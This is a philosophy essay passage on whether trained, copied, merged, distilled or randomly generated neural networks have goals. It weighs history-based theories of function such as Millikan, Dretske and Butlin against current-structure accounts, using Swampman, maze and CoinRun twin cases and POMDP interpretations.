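History-based accounts leave open how much of the past to include. Suppose a student learns to imitate the exit-trained network. If the teacher is held fixed, moving the exits would not have changed the moves the student learned. But moving them during the teacher's training would have produced a different teacher and so a different student. The student, taken together with its history, therefore counts as an agent that pursues exits only if that history includes the teacher's training. Ben's merge raises the same question. Different green signs would have changed one of its parents, and so the merge, but different rewards for reaching exits would have changed nothing.

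### What training selects for in language models

Philosophers who apply these ideas to language models have mostly asked what the models' internal states represent. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) say that a state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning has given it the function of doing so. The first requirement is fairly easy to meet because the contact can be indirect. Most people who can talk about uranium have only indirect contact with it, as does a model trained on text.

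The second requirement is harder to meet, because a model is first trained only to predict the next piece of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can still favour states for tracking the world. Their main example is fine-tuning in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. If people choose the more accurate answer, training favours states that help the model produce accurate answers, and an answer's accuracy depends on the world.

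Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about text prediction alone. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that it kept track of which squares belonged to which player. When they altered its internal record of a square, its predictions changed to match. Tracking the board had helped the network predict moves, so this tracking plausibly acquired a function. Ordinary text is much less orderly than a board game, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction to have this effect only in limited areas.

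A later draft of their paper considers networks with identical weights. In one case, a randomly initialised model happens to have the same weights as a fully trained one. They conclude that its states represent nothing, since no past selection makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. In another case, which they call Lucky Pre-Training, a model is trained only to predict text but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that was also fine-tuned. Its states have whatever contents learning to predict text can supply, but lack the contents that the other model's states gained from fine-tuning.

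If such contents also determine goals, the fine-tuned model might have the goal of answering truthfully while its twin does not. Butlin could reach a similar result for a different reason. He denies that models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs in training never affect their inputs. When fine-tuning rewards whole replies, each word becomes part of the input for the next, so a word can be worth producing because of what it helps the model write later.

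Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that it seems strange for a short final stage of training to matter so much, since fine-tuning isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether it represents anything. Some simple animals have states that represent things, and a complicated system might produce impressive outputs that represent nothing. The reply seems right, but the objection keeps some force in twin cases, where the final stage leaves a model with the same weights as its twin.

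*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that selection matters but disputes what training selects for. It argues that training on prediction makes a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then makes them represent what people believe rather than the world itself. The difference would show when people are wrong. If most of the people comparing answers think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, fine-tuning favours the answer "Sydney", even though they were trying to choose the accurate answer.

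Accuracy and human belief therefore coincide in most of the training, much as the coin and the end of the level do, and the question is which one the reward depended on. In the Sydney case the reward depended on belief, which favours the challenge. The argument is weaker when no human judges the output, as when a program runs a model's code and scores it by whether it works.

In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the states of language models may represent things that match no human concept, because their training is so unlike anything people go through. The same could be true of goals. People find "the coin" and "the end of the level" natural descriptions, but training might have favoured something that neither describes.

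### Which part of the past counts

A network's history usually includes several things that could give it a purpose, such as what its designer intended, what its training rewarded, and why people kept using it. These can differ, as when an engineer wants a network that reaches exits, but a bug in her code rewards it for reaching green signs instead. Nobody notices, because the signs in her mazes are always at the exits. A toy company then buys the network and keeps it for years because the figure it steers never bumps into walls.

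On Dretske's account the reward matters most, because what the network learned depended on what earned points. Butlin also looks to the process that shaped the network's outputs, and the engineer's hopes and the company's reasons played no part in that process. Millikan's account allows more than one function. The engineer's purpose might give the network the derived function of reaching exits, and if the company copies the network because it avoids walls, the copies could acquire the function of avoiding walls.

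*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that people's intentions are a better guide than training to what a system is for. On this account, a system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function, even if its training only rewarded predicting text.

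Engineers' intentions can give functions to the parts of a network even though engineers rarely know what those parts do. A part can get its function from what it contributes to a task that people want done. The abstract illustrates this with Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates and resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these minerals, but they wanted durable concrete, and the minerals have the function of forming plates because this helps make the concrete durable.

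The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit researchers who study the insides of networks. These researchers usually want to know why a model fails at the task people now use it for, which may have little to do with what its training favoured.

By this standard, if both owners use the maze twins to find exits, the twins have the same function regardless of their training, and both fail in the dead end with the green sign. The account also differs from current-structure accounts because it depends on the owners' intentions, which are outside the network. Identical networks in identical mazes could have different functions if one owner wanted exits and the other wanted signs.

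Deployment functions are less convincing as an account of goals. A chair is for sitting on because people intend it for that, but it has no goals. A network's owner can change what she intends the network to do without touching it, and it would be strange if this gave the network a new goal. Her intentions explain what counts as a failure for her. For the network to have a goal of its own, something in it presumably has to direct its behaviour towards the outcome, and people can intend a network to reach exits when it contains no such thing.

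### When a history begins

Shea allows Swampman to acquire contents as he learns from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly claim that even brief fine-tuning would start to give functions to the states of their accidental language model. This leaves open exactly when the first function appears. A single training step may change the weights very slightly, and almost everything the network does afterwards would still be due to chance.

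Lalor thinks Swampman needs very little history for his states to be about something. Suppose a fly is buzzing around Swampman's head when he forms, and he starts to wave it away. He keeps following the fly with his eyes, and what he sees sustains the states that control his hand. Without the fly, he would soon stop. The fly now helps to explain why those states persist, so they have become states about the fly. Lalor compares this to someone who rides a bicycle perfectly on her first try. Nobody would deny that she is riding, even though her learning was short.

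On this view, each of Swampman's thoughts needs its own connection to what it is about, so he doesn't acquire all his contents at once. The connection can be indirect. For example, his urge to climb a beech tree can come to be about beeches as he follows clues to where one is. Lalor rejects the idea that a single contact with Earth could settle what everything in Swampman's head is about, because Swampman could then think about people he had never heard of. Lalor also rejects Millikan and Neander's demand for an evolutionary history, since he sees no reason to treat evolution as more fundamental than other causes that keep a structure in place because of its effects.

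This quick route depends on feedback, and frozen weights don't respond to feedback. Suppose an untested random network steers a figure to the exit on its first run. Its weights stay the same, as they would have if the figure had walked into a wall. A brain that gets something right changes slightly, partly because it succeeded. So a frozen network can succeed a million times without acquiring functions in Lalor's way.

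A network's weights can acquire a history when someone decides to keep the network for its results, as the manager did with the warehouse network because the parcels were arriving. Using a network without making such a decision doesn't give its weights a history. Even a decision like the manager's may give the network a function but not a goal, because the manager did the learning and changed nothing about how the network chooses its outputs.

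A network's internal activity can also change during a run while its weights stay the same. Language models do something like this when they pick up a task from several worked examples in a prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this process can favour patterns of activity that suit the task, even when the task concerns the world and not just text. A state could then acquire a function during one conversation and lose it at the end. But if the network's weights arose by accident, so did its ability to pick up tasks, and Neander could call the whole process replica-learning.

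If, from today, Ada and Ben both keep their networks because the networks reach exits, both networks begin to acquire the function of reaching exits, though Ada's already had it. The earlier history of Ben's network still counts, so it may also have any functions it inherited from the network that found green signs and the network that avoided walls.

### The verdicts

The table applies four kinds of account to these cases. The copy was copied from the exit-trained network, which is also the student's teacher. The merge is Ben's, and its parent networks were trained by reward. The selection column gives the network's function, including any derived function in Millikan's sense, but having a function doesn't amount to having a goal. The last column gives what the network and the process that created it would pursue together. Most entries extend the accounts to cases their authors don't discuss.

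| Case | Selection (Millikan) | Learning (Dretske) | Learning what leads to reward (Butlin) | Would have adapted (Kenton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Reaching exits | Exits, if the original's learning counts as the copy's own | Exits | Exits, if one includes the original's training |
| Ben's untested merge | Finding signs and avoiding walls, if it inherits functions | Unclear, because only its parents learned | Perhaps signs and avoiding walls, but not exits | Signs and avoiding walls, if one includes the parents' training |
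| Student | Imitating the teacher or reaching exits, depending on which explanation counts | It can act, because it learned | No goal | Exits, but only if one includes the teacher's training |
| Random network, untested | None | No actions | No goal | None |
| Random network, kept for reaching exits | Reaching exits | No actions, because it never learned | Doubtful, because the search scored whole attempts but the network learned nothing | Exits, if one includes the search |
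| Coin twins | Coins for one, the end of the level for the other | Coins for one, the end of the level for the other | Different goals, unless the goal is reward itself | Coins for one, the end of the level for the other |

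## Whether the case can be dismissed as a fantasy

On most history-based accounts, an untested random network has no goals, even if its weights match a trained network's. Many people find that as hard to accept as the claim that Swampman has no thoughts. Defenders of these accounts often reply that a theory of real minds doesn't have to accommodate an imaginary creature. Several philosophers discussed this reply in a 1996 set of papers on Swampman in the journal *Mind & Language*. The reply is harder to make about networks, because some of the networks in question exist.

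### Alike for a reason

In her 1996 paper, Millikan asks what makes a group of things worth studying as a group. She calls a group a real kind if what we learn from some members tends to hold for the others, and for a good reason. For gold, the reason is that all samples have the same inner structure. Frogs have no exact structure in common, since their genes vary, but a student who dissects one frog still learns about frogs in general. Frogs are alike because their genes are copied from earlier frogs and natural selection keeps removing harmful changes. Manufactured things can form rough real kinds too, and one of her examples is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, a car.

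Millikan thinks humans form a real kind, as frogs do, and that beliefs and desires do too. Swampman doesn't belong to the human kind, because no shared history explains why he resembles us. She grants that he and Davidson belong to another real kind, whose members have exactly the same inner structure. Studying Swampman could reveal that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which studying other people never could.

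Millikan accepts that because humans generally salivate at food, Davidson probably does, and so his duplicate Swampman probably does too. But she denies that this argument reveals any empirical connection between Swampman and humans in general. It works because we already know whom he duplicates. Swamp people have nothing in common other than being duplicates of humans, and we could turn any of them into a swamp Eiffel Tower by changing one molecule at a time.

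In the same exchange, Karen Neander objects that philosophers have no right to change the biologists' definition of a species, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*. Millikan agrees about the definition but asks what depends on it, since otherwise the dispute might be only about words. She answers that no single empirical science could cover both humans and swamp people unless it also covered every other physical object.

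Twin networks belong to one real kind, the kind based on inner structure. The maze twins will do the same thing in any new maze because their weights are identical. Millikan could accept this and still deny that it gives them the same goals, since she thinks desires belong to kinds that depend on history.

### Miracles, doctors and ducks

Daniel Dennett was more dismissive of the case. In *Get Real*, a reply to his critics, Dennett (1994) grouped Swampmen with smiling demons and saw no reason for a theory of belief to cover either. Some philosophers want such a theory to hold in every logically possible world, including worlds that break the laws of nature. Dennett thought they wanted this because they believed in real essences, which he did not.

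Millikan also wonders whether Swampman is possible. Biologists told her that nobody could make haemoglobin by throwing the right smaller molecules together, because the molecules wouldn't stick. The laws of physics might allow a body's decay in a swamp to happen in reverse, but she suggests that the resulting Swampman would also work in reverse, so that his immediate memories would be of movements he was about to make.

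Networks don't raise this difficulty. A computer can store any list of weights, and the one-weight runs showed that strict twins with different training data are easy to make. Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* treats it as a choice whether meaning requires a history of optimization or only a structure that looks optimized. Swampman's thoughts have meaning under the second option. If Demski chose the first, he would mostly accept that they refer to nothing, because the case needs a "thermodynamic miracle" and so doesn't seem important for AI safety. That reasoning is fair for a language model that arose by chance, since a random draw has almost no chance of matching even a small trained one. But the coin twins need only two reward rules, one seed and deterministic equipment.

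In "Equal Rights for Swamp-Persons", which Richmond describes, Louise Antony pointed out that an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. So biology doesn't need to exclude Swampman, at least when its purpose is medical. Millikan allows that Swampman's organs can work well or badly relative to an observer's interests, and she could say that the oncologist is such an observer. Similarly, an engineer who wants the maze network to stop entering dead ends can repair it without knowing what its training rewarded. But the repair meets the engineer's standard of success, and doesn't show whether the network had failed by a standard of its own.

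Lalor suggests why people are so reluctant to deny that Swampman thinks. It is sensible to assume that something that looks, walks and quacks like a duck is a duck, but only because exceptions are so improbable. Swampman is stipulated to be an exception, so we can't rely on that assumption in his case. Our first reaction to twin networks may be unreliable for the same reason. When two large networks have identical weights, one is usually a copy of the other, so they also share a history. If our sense that identical weights mean identical goals comes from such cases, it isn't good evidence about twins whose histories differ, though it could still be right.

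### The comparison with water

In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), David Papineau offered a different defence. He had previously argued that a powerful theory could override our intuitions about Swampman. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to eat Swamppeople. If they have no beliefs or desires, they can't make plans, and most people who eat meat think it acceptable to kill animals that can't make plans. Papineau thought killing Swampman for meat would clearly be wrong, so he needed a better answer.

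Papineau separates a role from whatever fills it. The everyday idea of water is of a colourless, tasteless liquid that we can drink, and chemists discovered that H₂O fits this description. A thirsty traveller would be just as glad to find a pool of XYZ, an imaginary liquid that fits it equally well. That is no objection to chemistry, because the chemists' claim was only about what fills the role in the actual world. Papineau thinks teleosemantics likewise claims only that states with a history of selection fill the roles of belief and desire in the actual world. In an imaginary world other states might fill them, and our moral concern would depend on the role. It would then be wrong to eat Swampman, but teleosemantics could still be true.

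This defence protects the theory by narrowing it. Papineau leaves open whether an imagined Swampman would have desires, because he thinks the answer depends on what the English word "desire" refers to. Swampman has no desires if the word always refers to the sort of state that fills the role in the actual world, but he does have them if it refers to whatever fills the role in the imagined world. So a philosopher who relies on this defence can't also use the theory to show that an imagined random network has no goals, unless she adds a claim about what "desire" means.

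The comparison also assumes that history plays the same role for desires as being H₂O does for water. Peter Schulte has objected that being H₂O explains the features by which we recognise water, but Davidson's distant past can't explain how his brain works today, since Swampman's brain works the same way without it. One answer, suggested by Millikan's definition of a real kind, is that history explains why many separate things are alike. A maze network's weights explain why it steers towards green signs, but not why a thousand networks that started from different random weights all do so. Their shared training might explain that.

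### Real cases

Papineau admits that actual counterexamples would matter more than imaginary ones. Chemists can set aside a few odd molecules, such as those of heavy water, for the sake of a simpler theory. But if there were many actual Swamppeople, he says, states with a history of selection would not be what fills the roles of belief and desire, and teleosemantics would be false.

Some critics have therefore looked for real cases. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious fails. Richmond lists Peters among several philosophers who appeal to organisms with new traits that selection hasn't yet acted on. Richmond thinks such examples invite endless quibbling, because an opponent can usually find an older, selected mechanism behind the new trait. Random alterations to a pretrained language model have the same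 drawback. An alteration may improve the model's mathematics before anyone tests it, but it does so by changing abilities that came from pretraining.

Networks with entirely random weights avoid this problem, and people can produce them in any quantity. Suppose a maze has ten junctions and a simple controller stores a random choice of left or right for each. On average, one controller in 1,024 will reach the exit. If someone generates a million and keeps them all without testing them, nearly a thousand will be able to reach the exit, and none will have a history of selection. But a list of ten turns hardly fills the role of a desire. A network that could find the exit in unfamiliar mazes would come closer, and random draws produce such networks far less often.

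Papineau's defence therefore works for now, because the swamp networks that are easy to find are too simple to have goals on almost anyone's view. The defence would be in doubt if small networks could have goals, because people could then make as many actual counterexamples as they liked.

### Taking history away

Richmond accepts part of the standard defence. He agrees that we can't treat Swampman as an example of a creature with representations and study him to learn what representation is. Even if scientists would explain Swampman in terms of representations, that wouldn't prove he had any, just as modelling traffic as a fluid doesn't prove that traffic is a fluid. But Richmond thinks Swampman is better used to test whether scientific explanations still work when history is removed from a case.

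Research on frogs uses the same method. A frog will starve among dead flies but leap at almost any small object that moves like an insect. Researchers have shown frogs and toads imitations of prey, including cardboard cutouts, to find out which features their hunting depends on. The cardboard doesn't have to be a real insect, because the conclusion is about how the animals hunt. In other experiments, researchers disable part of an animal's brain and see whether the animal can still perform a task. If the animal performs as well as before and in the same way, the task probably didn't depend on that part.

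Richmond imagines that Swampman goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another, and that neither team knows which man it has. Each team scans its man's brain, tracks his eye movements, and models how he remembers things and finds his way around. Richmond can't see any way in which Swampman's team would do worse. Its models would predict his behaviour and describe how his brain works just as well, and they would be just as useful to a doctor.

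Richmond concludes that these explanations don't depend on a history of selection. Teleosemanticists themselves hold that the role of representation in scientific explanations should determine how we define it. If they are right, he argues, the definition shouldn't mention selection either. He makes an exception for questions about the past, such as how a brain evolved.

One objection is that a creature with no history has nothing to succeed at. Richmond answers it by describing success without reference to selection. Another objection is that Swampman has a short history by the time he reaches the laboratory. He has probably learned something on the way, and some teleosemanticists count learning as selection. Richmond replies that we can send him there sooner, because the trial doesn't depend on how long he has existed. If Richmond's opponents insist that even a few moments of selection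 are enough, they have to explain why they also appeal to evolution, when removing it made no difference to the explanations.

### A trial with two interpretability teams

Interpretability researchers study how a network's internal activity produces its outputs. Suppose one team receives the exit-trained maze network and another the sign-trained one. An assistant removes names and dates from the files and withholds the training records. Each team can run its network in any maze, record the activity of its neurons and switch parts of it off.

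The teams might find a group of neurons that respond to green signs. When they switch these neurons off, the figure wanders, and when they activate them, it heads for a blank wall. Both teams would then predict that the figure will follow a green sign into a dead end. Richmond has to argue that Swampman's laboratory would do as well as Davidson's, but here the files match bit for bit, so both teams must get the same results if they run the same tests in the same way. The objection about short-term selection doesn't arise either, because the weights stay fixed.

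The trial doesn't show that training records are useless. Richmond warns that an experimenter who removes one resource may change how people perform the task. In a study of depth perception, for instance, researchers removed the cues that require two eyes, but the participants did well anyway because the pictures accidentally contained cues that one eye could use. Without the records, the interpretability teams may test more mazes than usual. A team that knew every training exit had a green sign over it would probably suspect the signs much sooner. But both sides already accept that training history can be used as evidence of a network's goals.

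A defender of history-based accounts could say that the exit-trained network goes wrong in the dead end and its twin does not, so one team misses a mistake. The teams have the same evidence, so if they reason from it in the same way, they will reach the same verdict and one of them will be wrong, however many tests they run. Richmond would presumably ask what the mistaken team fails to explain, since it can predict every move the figure makes and trace each one to the neurons responsible.

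She doesn't have to accept that test. Suppose two jewellers examine the grandmother's gold ring and its exact duplicate without knowing which is which. Their reports would be identical too, but only one ring belonged to the grandmother. Identical reports show that history makes no difference to what the jewellers, or the interpretability teams, set out to explain. To conclude that it makes no difference to goals, we also have to assume that goals are only what explanations of behaviour require. Richmond's opponents accept a similar assumption about representation in cognitive science. The assumption is more doubtful for goals, because people also talk about goals to say what would count as failure.

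The defender might also say that the teams can't generalise. Millikan and Neander both want a science of the mind to support reliable or wide generalisations, and Richmond replies that generalising is only one of its aims. The defender seems to be partly right about networks, because knowing how engineers trained one network can tell us what to expect from others they trained in the same way with different seeds, whose weights will differ.

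However, this argument doesn't help her with the coin twins. Their two reward rules agree on every attempt in the training levels, so they produce the same network for any given seed. If the engineers trained a thousand networks under each rule with the same thousand seeds, they would have two identical collections, and any generalisation about how the networks in one collection behave would be true of the other. If we widened the first group to include all coin-rewarded agents, even those trained on levels with coins in varied places, it would lead us to expect the wrong behaviour, because many of those agents would pursue a moved coin and the original agent ignores it. By Millikan's standard of reliable generalisation, then, the coin twins seem to belong together.

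### Which networks are alike by accident

Millikan objects that Swampman resembles us only by accident, but a copied network resembles the original because somebody copied it. Copying is also one of her reasons for counting frogs as a real kind, so there is as much reason to group a copied network with trained networks as to group a frog with other frogs.

A student network also resembles its teacher because its training reduced the differences between their outputs. Butlin denies that such a student has goals, but he can't argue that the resemblance is a coincidence, so he has to rely on his claim that agency requires learning which actions lead to reward.

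If a program generates random networks and keeps only those that pass a test, the ones it keeps will resemble trained networks on that test because it discarded the rest. The resemblance may be weaker on new examples, but in Peleg and Hein's comparison such networks still did far better than chance. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, which helps explain this result.

Ben's merged network resembles its parent networks because he averaged their weights, but it matches Ada's by coincidence. If we learned that a stranger had made a network by merging two maze networks, we would have some idea of what it might do, but no reason to expect it to match Ada's perfectly.

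The objection that the resemblance to a trained network is accidental does apply to the random network that nobody tested. Its outputs may be simple for the same reason other random networks' outputs are, but nothing about how it arose would lead us to expect it to reach exits. A defender can reasonably cite this luck as a reason not to group its states with the trained network's goals.

She can't say this about the coin twins. Each agent has a full history of rewards and updates, and their weights match because two programs did the same calculation. The defence was meant to show that a creature without the right sort of past might have no desires at all, and it can't be used to work out which of two pasts produces which goal. If she thinks one agent's goal is the coin and the other's is the end of the level, she has to show that the two reward rules selected for different things, even though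 they gave the same reward every time.

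## What current-structure accounts say about each case

On a current-structure account, nothing in the coin twins' training could give them different goals, so there is no need to work out what each reward rule selected for. The difficulty is identifying the goal they share. Defenders of the account must also explain whether running past a coin is a mistake, using only facts about what the agents are like now and where they are.

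### Why twins in the same setting match

On current-structure accounts, twins in the same setting and the same momentary state don't differ in anything relevant to whether they have goals or what those goals are. They therefore have the same goals, or neither has any, whether their weights came from training, merging, distillation or chance.

The condition about momentary state matters for networks that carry information from one step to the next. If one user asks a language model for a poem and another asks its twin to add up a bill, a current-structure account can attribute different goals to the twins even though they have the same weights. It can do so because each request is still in the text that the network is processing.

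It is less obvious what belongs to the setting. Some accounts include only the mazes and the machines the networks run on. Others also include the people who use the networks and what those people want, so twins with different users can have different goals.

### What a part contributes

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins gave the best-known account of function that doesn't depend on the past. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* describes it as a method that explains what a whole system can do by the simpler things its parts can do. A part's function is what it contributes to that explanation. The heart's function is therefore to pump if we want to explain how blood gets round the body, but to make a noise if we want to explain how a doctor can count a patient's heartbeats through a stethoscope.

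In the training levels, the coin agents can reach both the coin and the end of the level. The same parts, such as neurons that respond to obstacles and neurons that make the figure jump, can explain either ability. When somebody moves the coin, the agents keep the second ability and largely lose the first. Cummins's theory can describe this change, but it doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* makes this objection to Cummins-style functions in general, because on these accounts a part that stops making its usual contribution is merely playing a different causal role.

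*Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that functional analysis mainly aims to explain what a system can do now, not why its parts are there. Cummins also wasn't trying to say what those parts are supposed to do. Millikan treats "Cummins functions" and her own history-based functions as two notions that both seem useful in biology. An engineer could therefore explain all of a network's behaviour in Cummins's way and still think that its goals depend on its training.

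### Goals that predict behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance deals with goals directly. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, summarise it as a comparison between two ways of predicting a system's behaviour. We can use the laws that govern its physical parts, or we can treat it as rational and work out what it would do given certain beliefs and desires. If the second way improves our predictions, we should interpret the system as an agent.

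Anyone who has a network's weights can predict every move by running it. Attributing a goal to the network can't make those predictions more accurate, but it can make them much easier, and it can help people who don't have the weights. The goal that best predicts one twin's behavior also best predicts the other's.

Suppose the coin agent would run past a coin in the middle of a level 10% of the time if it wanted coins, and 90% of the time if it wanted to reach the end. In levels with the coin at the end, the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so observing the agent there doesn't change the odds between them. But each time the agent runs past a coin in the middle of a level, the odds that it wants to reach the end rather than get coins increase by a factor of nine. After ten such observations, they have increased by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

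On this view, moving the coin shows that neither twin wants coins, not even the one whose engineer rewarded it for getting them. It doesn't show that the twins want to reach the end. "Go right" predicts their behaviour better, since the CoinRun agent ran through the open wall every time it got there. If we can predict the twins just as easily by treating them as devices that press "right" and jump at obstacles, the intentional stance gives us no reason to attribute a goal to either of them.

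### Solving a decision problem

Biehl and Virgo don't compare predictions. They assume that we know exactly how a machine works and ask whether its workings are consistent with its having certain beliefs and a certain goal. For the goal they use a kind of problem called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, an agent can't see the true state of its world, but receives clues about it. At each step it chooses an action *a* and earns a reward *r*(*h*, *a*) that depends on the action and the hidden state *h*. A solution is a rule for choosing actions that makes the expected value of

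*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

as large as possible, where γ discounts later rewards, as it did in Q-learning.

To interpret a machine as solving such a problem, we match each of its internal states to a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The match must meet two conditions. When the machine receives a clue, its new internal state must match the belief that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, derives from the old belief and the clue. The machine's output must also always be the best action given its belief.

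Take a machine that stores a whole number *n*, which starts at 0. A lamp points left or right at each step. The machine adds 1 to *n* when the lamp points left and subtracts 1 when it points right, and it outputs "left" whenever *n* is above 0 and "right" otherwise. Now suppose that an exit lies permanently on one side, that each side is equally likely at the start, and that the lamp points to the correct side 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the exit is on the left is

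3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 1)

which is 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after one "left" and 0.9 after two. If the reward is 1 point for choosing the exit's side, the machine always makes a best choice. Its number therefore counts as a belief about the exit, and choosing the exit's side counts as its goal.

The machine never receives these points. Biehl and Virgo note that the rewards and hidden states belong to the interpretation and need not physically exist. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they ignore how the machine was created, so their definition applies equally to a counter that an engineer trained and to one that came about by accident.

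However, a different goal fits the same counter. Suppose the reward is 1 point for guessing which way the lamp will point next. After two "lefts", the chance that it points left again is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so "left" is still the best choice. The same action is best for both goals whatever the lamp has done, much as it was for the exit and the sign in the training mazes.

The definition also allows trivial goals. For any deterministic machine, we can let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's internal state and award a point whenever the machine gives the output it in fact gives in that state. Everything the machine does is then optimal, and its goal is to behave exactly as it does. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition only as an example of what a precise account might look like, and say that other notions of an agent are possible.

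Beliefs make it even harder to identify a goal. When a coin agent runs past a coin, we can interpret it as wanting to reach the end, or as wanting coins and being certain that they are always at the end, whatever the picture shows. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, and their conditions don't limit what a machine does after an input that its supposed beliefs rule out. So moving the coin excludes an agent that wants coins and believes what it sees, but not one that wants coins and is badly mistaken about where they are.

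A defender of the current-structure view can answer that we shouldn't attribute beliefs about coins to an agent unless something inside it tracks coins. The CoinRun agent's critic, at least, gave almost the same estimates with and without a coin. The defender can also accept that some networks have no single determinate goal. The twins would then still match in the sense that they have the same range of possible goals.

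### Structure that looks optimised

In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski calls a thing structurally optimised if we can predict many of its features by supposing that they serve some purpose, however they came about. If an untested, randomly generated network happens to have the same weights as a trained one, it is structurally optimised but not what he calls historically optimised.

One attraction of relying on structural optimisation is that it avoids a regress. If a network gets its purpose from an engineer, and the engineer gets hers from evolution, some first purpose seems necessary to start the chain. On the structural view, purposes can build up gradually from processes that arose by chance.

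A drawback of current-structure accounts is that they allow accidents to have meaning. Gas particles move through so many arrangements that some will spell "1+1=2". A program that prints random strings of five characters, each drawn from the 95 on a standard keyboard, will print "1+1=2" about once in 7.7 billion strings. If structure is enough for meaning, that string seems to mean that one and one make two.

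The best way to predict the program's output is to assume that it is random, but Demski doubts, though he isn't certain, that this stops such a string from looking optimised. We want to be able to judge things one at a time, and the hypothesis of a meaningful message predicts that one string very well.

James Diacoumis, whose comment on an earlier post prompted the essay, thinks instead that content belongs to states that one mechanism produces and another uses. The chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates these roles with monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. The monkey that calls is the producer and the one that responds is the consumer. On the standard account, a call's content is the situation in which the response would help the responding monkey survive.

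Diacoumis drops the requirement that selection shaped the producer and consumer mechanisms and asks only that they play these causal roles now. Letters in gas then mean nothing by themselves, because no suitable mechanism produced them. If somebody reads them, the content is in the reader. Swampman's states have content because he has working producers and consumers. An untested random network's states would also have content if some of its neurons responded to green signs and others used those responses to steer.

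The chance letters are less of a problem for goals, because they don't guide behavior. A leaf that the wind happens to blow through a maze to the exit is a closer comparison. Saying that the leaf wants the exit predicts that one path perfectly, but the leaf would take the same path if we moved the exit. On a current-structure account, we can rule out the leaf by considering what would happen in other mazes. The same test can distinguish a network that finds exits from one that got lucky once.

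Diacoumis himself worries that a state may have several possible consumers. In the coin agents, the part that chooses actions might use a state that responds to the end wall to keep the figure moving, while the critic uses the same state to predict reward. On the standard account, the history of selection determines which use matters. Without that history, we also can't say when a response is appropriate. Running right is appropriate if a coin lies to the right, or if the end of the level does, and we can't tell from the producer or the consumer which of these the agents need.

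### Finding a standard of failure

How a system corrects itself might provide such a standard. *Autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* argues that when an artefact has mechanisms that compensate for disturbances, what they work to keep stable defines what counts as the artefact being broken. Nobody has to have explicitly intended that standard. We could apply this to a maze network by pushing its figure off course and seeing what the network steers it back to.

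The coin agents generally don't go back for a coin they have passed, but they do get round obstacles and keep going right. So if they have a standard of success, it has more to do with going right than with coins. The agent trained with ACE turned back for a coin, which is what the opposite result would look like. The result is the same for both twins, and we can get it without knowing how they were trained.

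This method has trouble with damaged networks. Suppose the scrambled copy of the exit-trained network steers figures back into corners even when we push them away. If we judge the copy by its corrections, it is a working corner-finder rather than a broken exit-finder. Some people will accept that, but anyone who thinks the copy is broken needs a standard that the damage didn't change.

Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, keeps the idea that a state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about it, but defines function by what would happen if things were slightly different. Roughly, a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, its success in passing on its genes directly or through relatives. If Swampman's heart pumped blood, that would contribute to his inclusive fitness, so pumping blood is its function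 even though it has no history.

Nanay defines functions by comparing possible worlds, or ways things could have been. A trait has the function of doing *F* if, in some fairly close world other than the actual one, it does *F* and this raises fitness, and that world is closer to the actual one than any where it does *F* without raising fitness. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because in nearby worlds it pumps and this raises fitness.

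Networks don't pass on genes, but *A Modal Theory of Function* sketches a version for artefacts in which the user's goals replace fitness. The slinky began as a spring for a horsepower monitor on battleships. Its function is now to "walk" downstairs, because that would serve its users' goals. A laptop holding a door open doesn't thereby have the function of a doorstop, since there may be equally close possible worlds where holding the door open doesn't serve its owner's goals.

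Suppose both coin agents belong to people who want coins. In nearby worlds where either agent fetches a coin, this helps its owner, so fetching coins is a function of both. Both are therefore malfunctioning when they run past a coin. If both owners want the figure to reach the end, both agents are working properly. What each agent's training rewarded is irrelevant in either case.

This standard of failure comes from the owners, as it did with deployment functions, so it doesn't give the agents goals of their own. Nanay's theory of representation isn't meant to do that either. He leaves out beliefs and desires and covers only the states that directly guide movement, such as the one that represents where a cup is as you reach for it.

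Someone who catches a live hand grenade is guided by accurate information, but the catch is fatal. Nanay responds to this case by arguing that the same information would help in nearby worlds, for instance by letting the person duck. Similarly, in the dead end, both maze twins may represent the green sign's position accurately, but that doesn't settle whether the sign is their goal.

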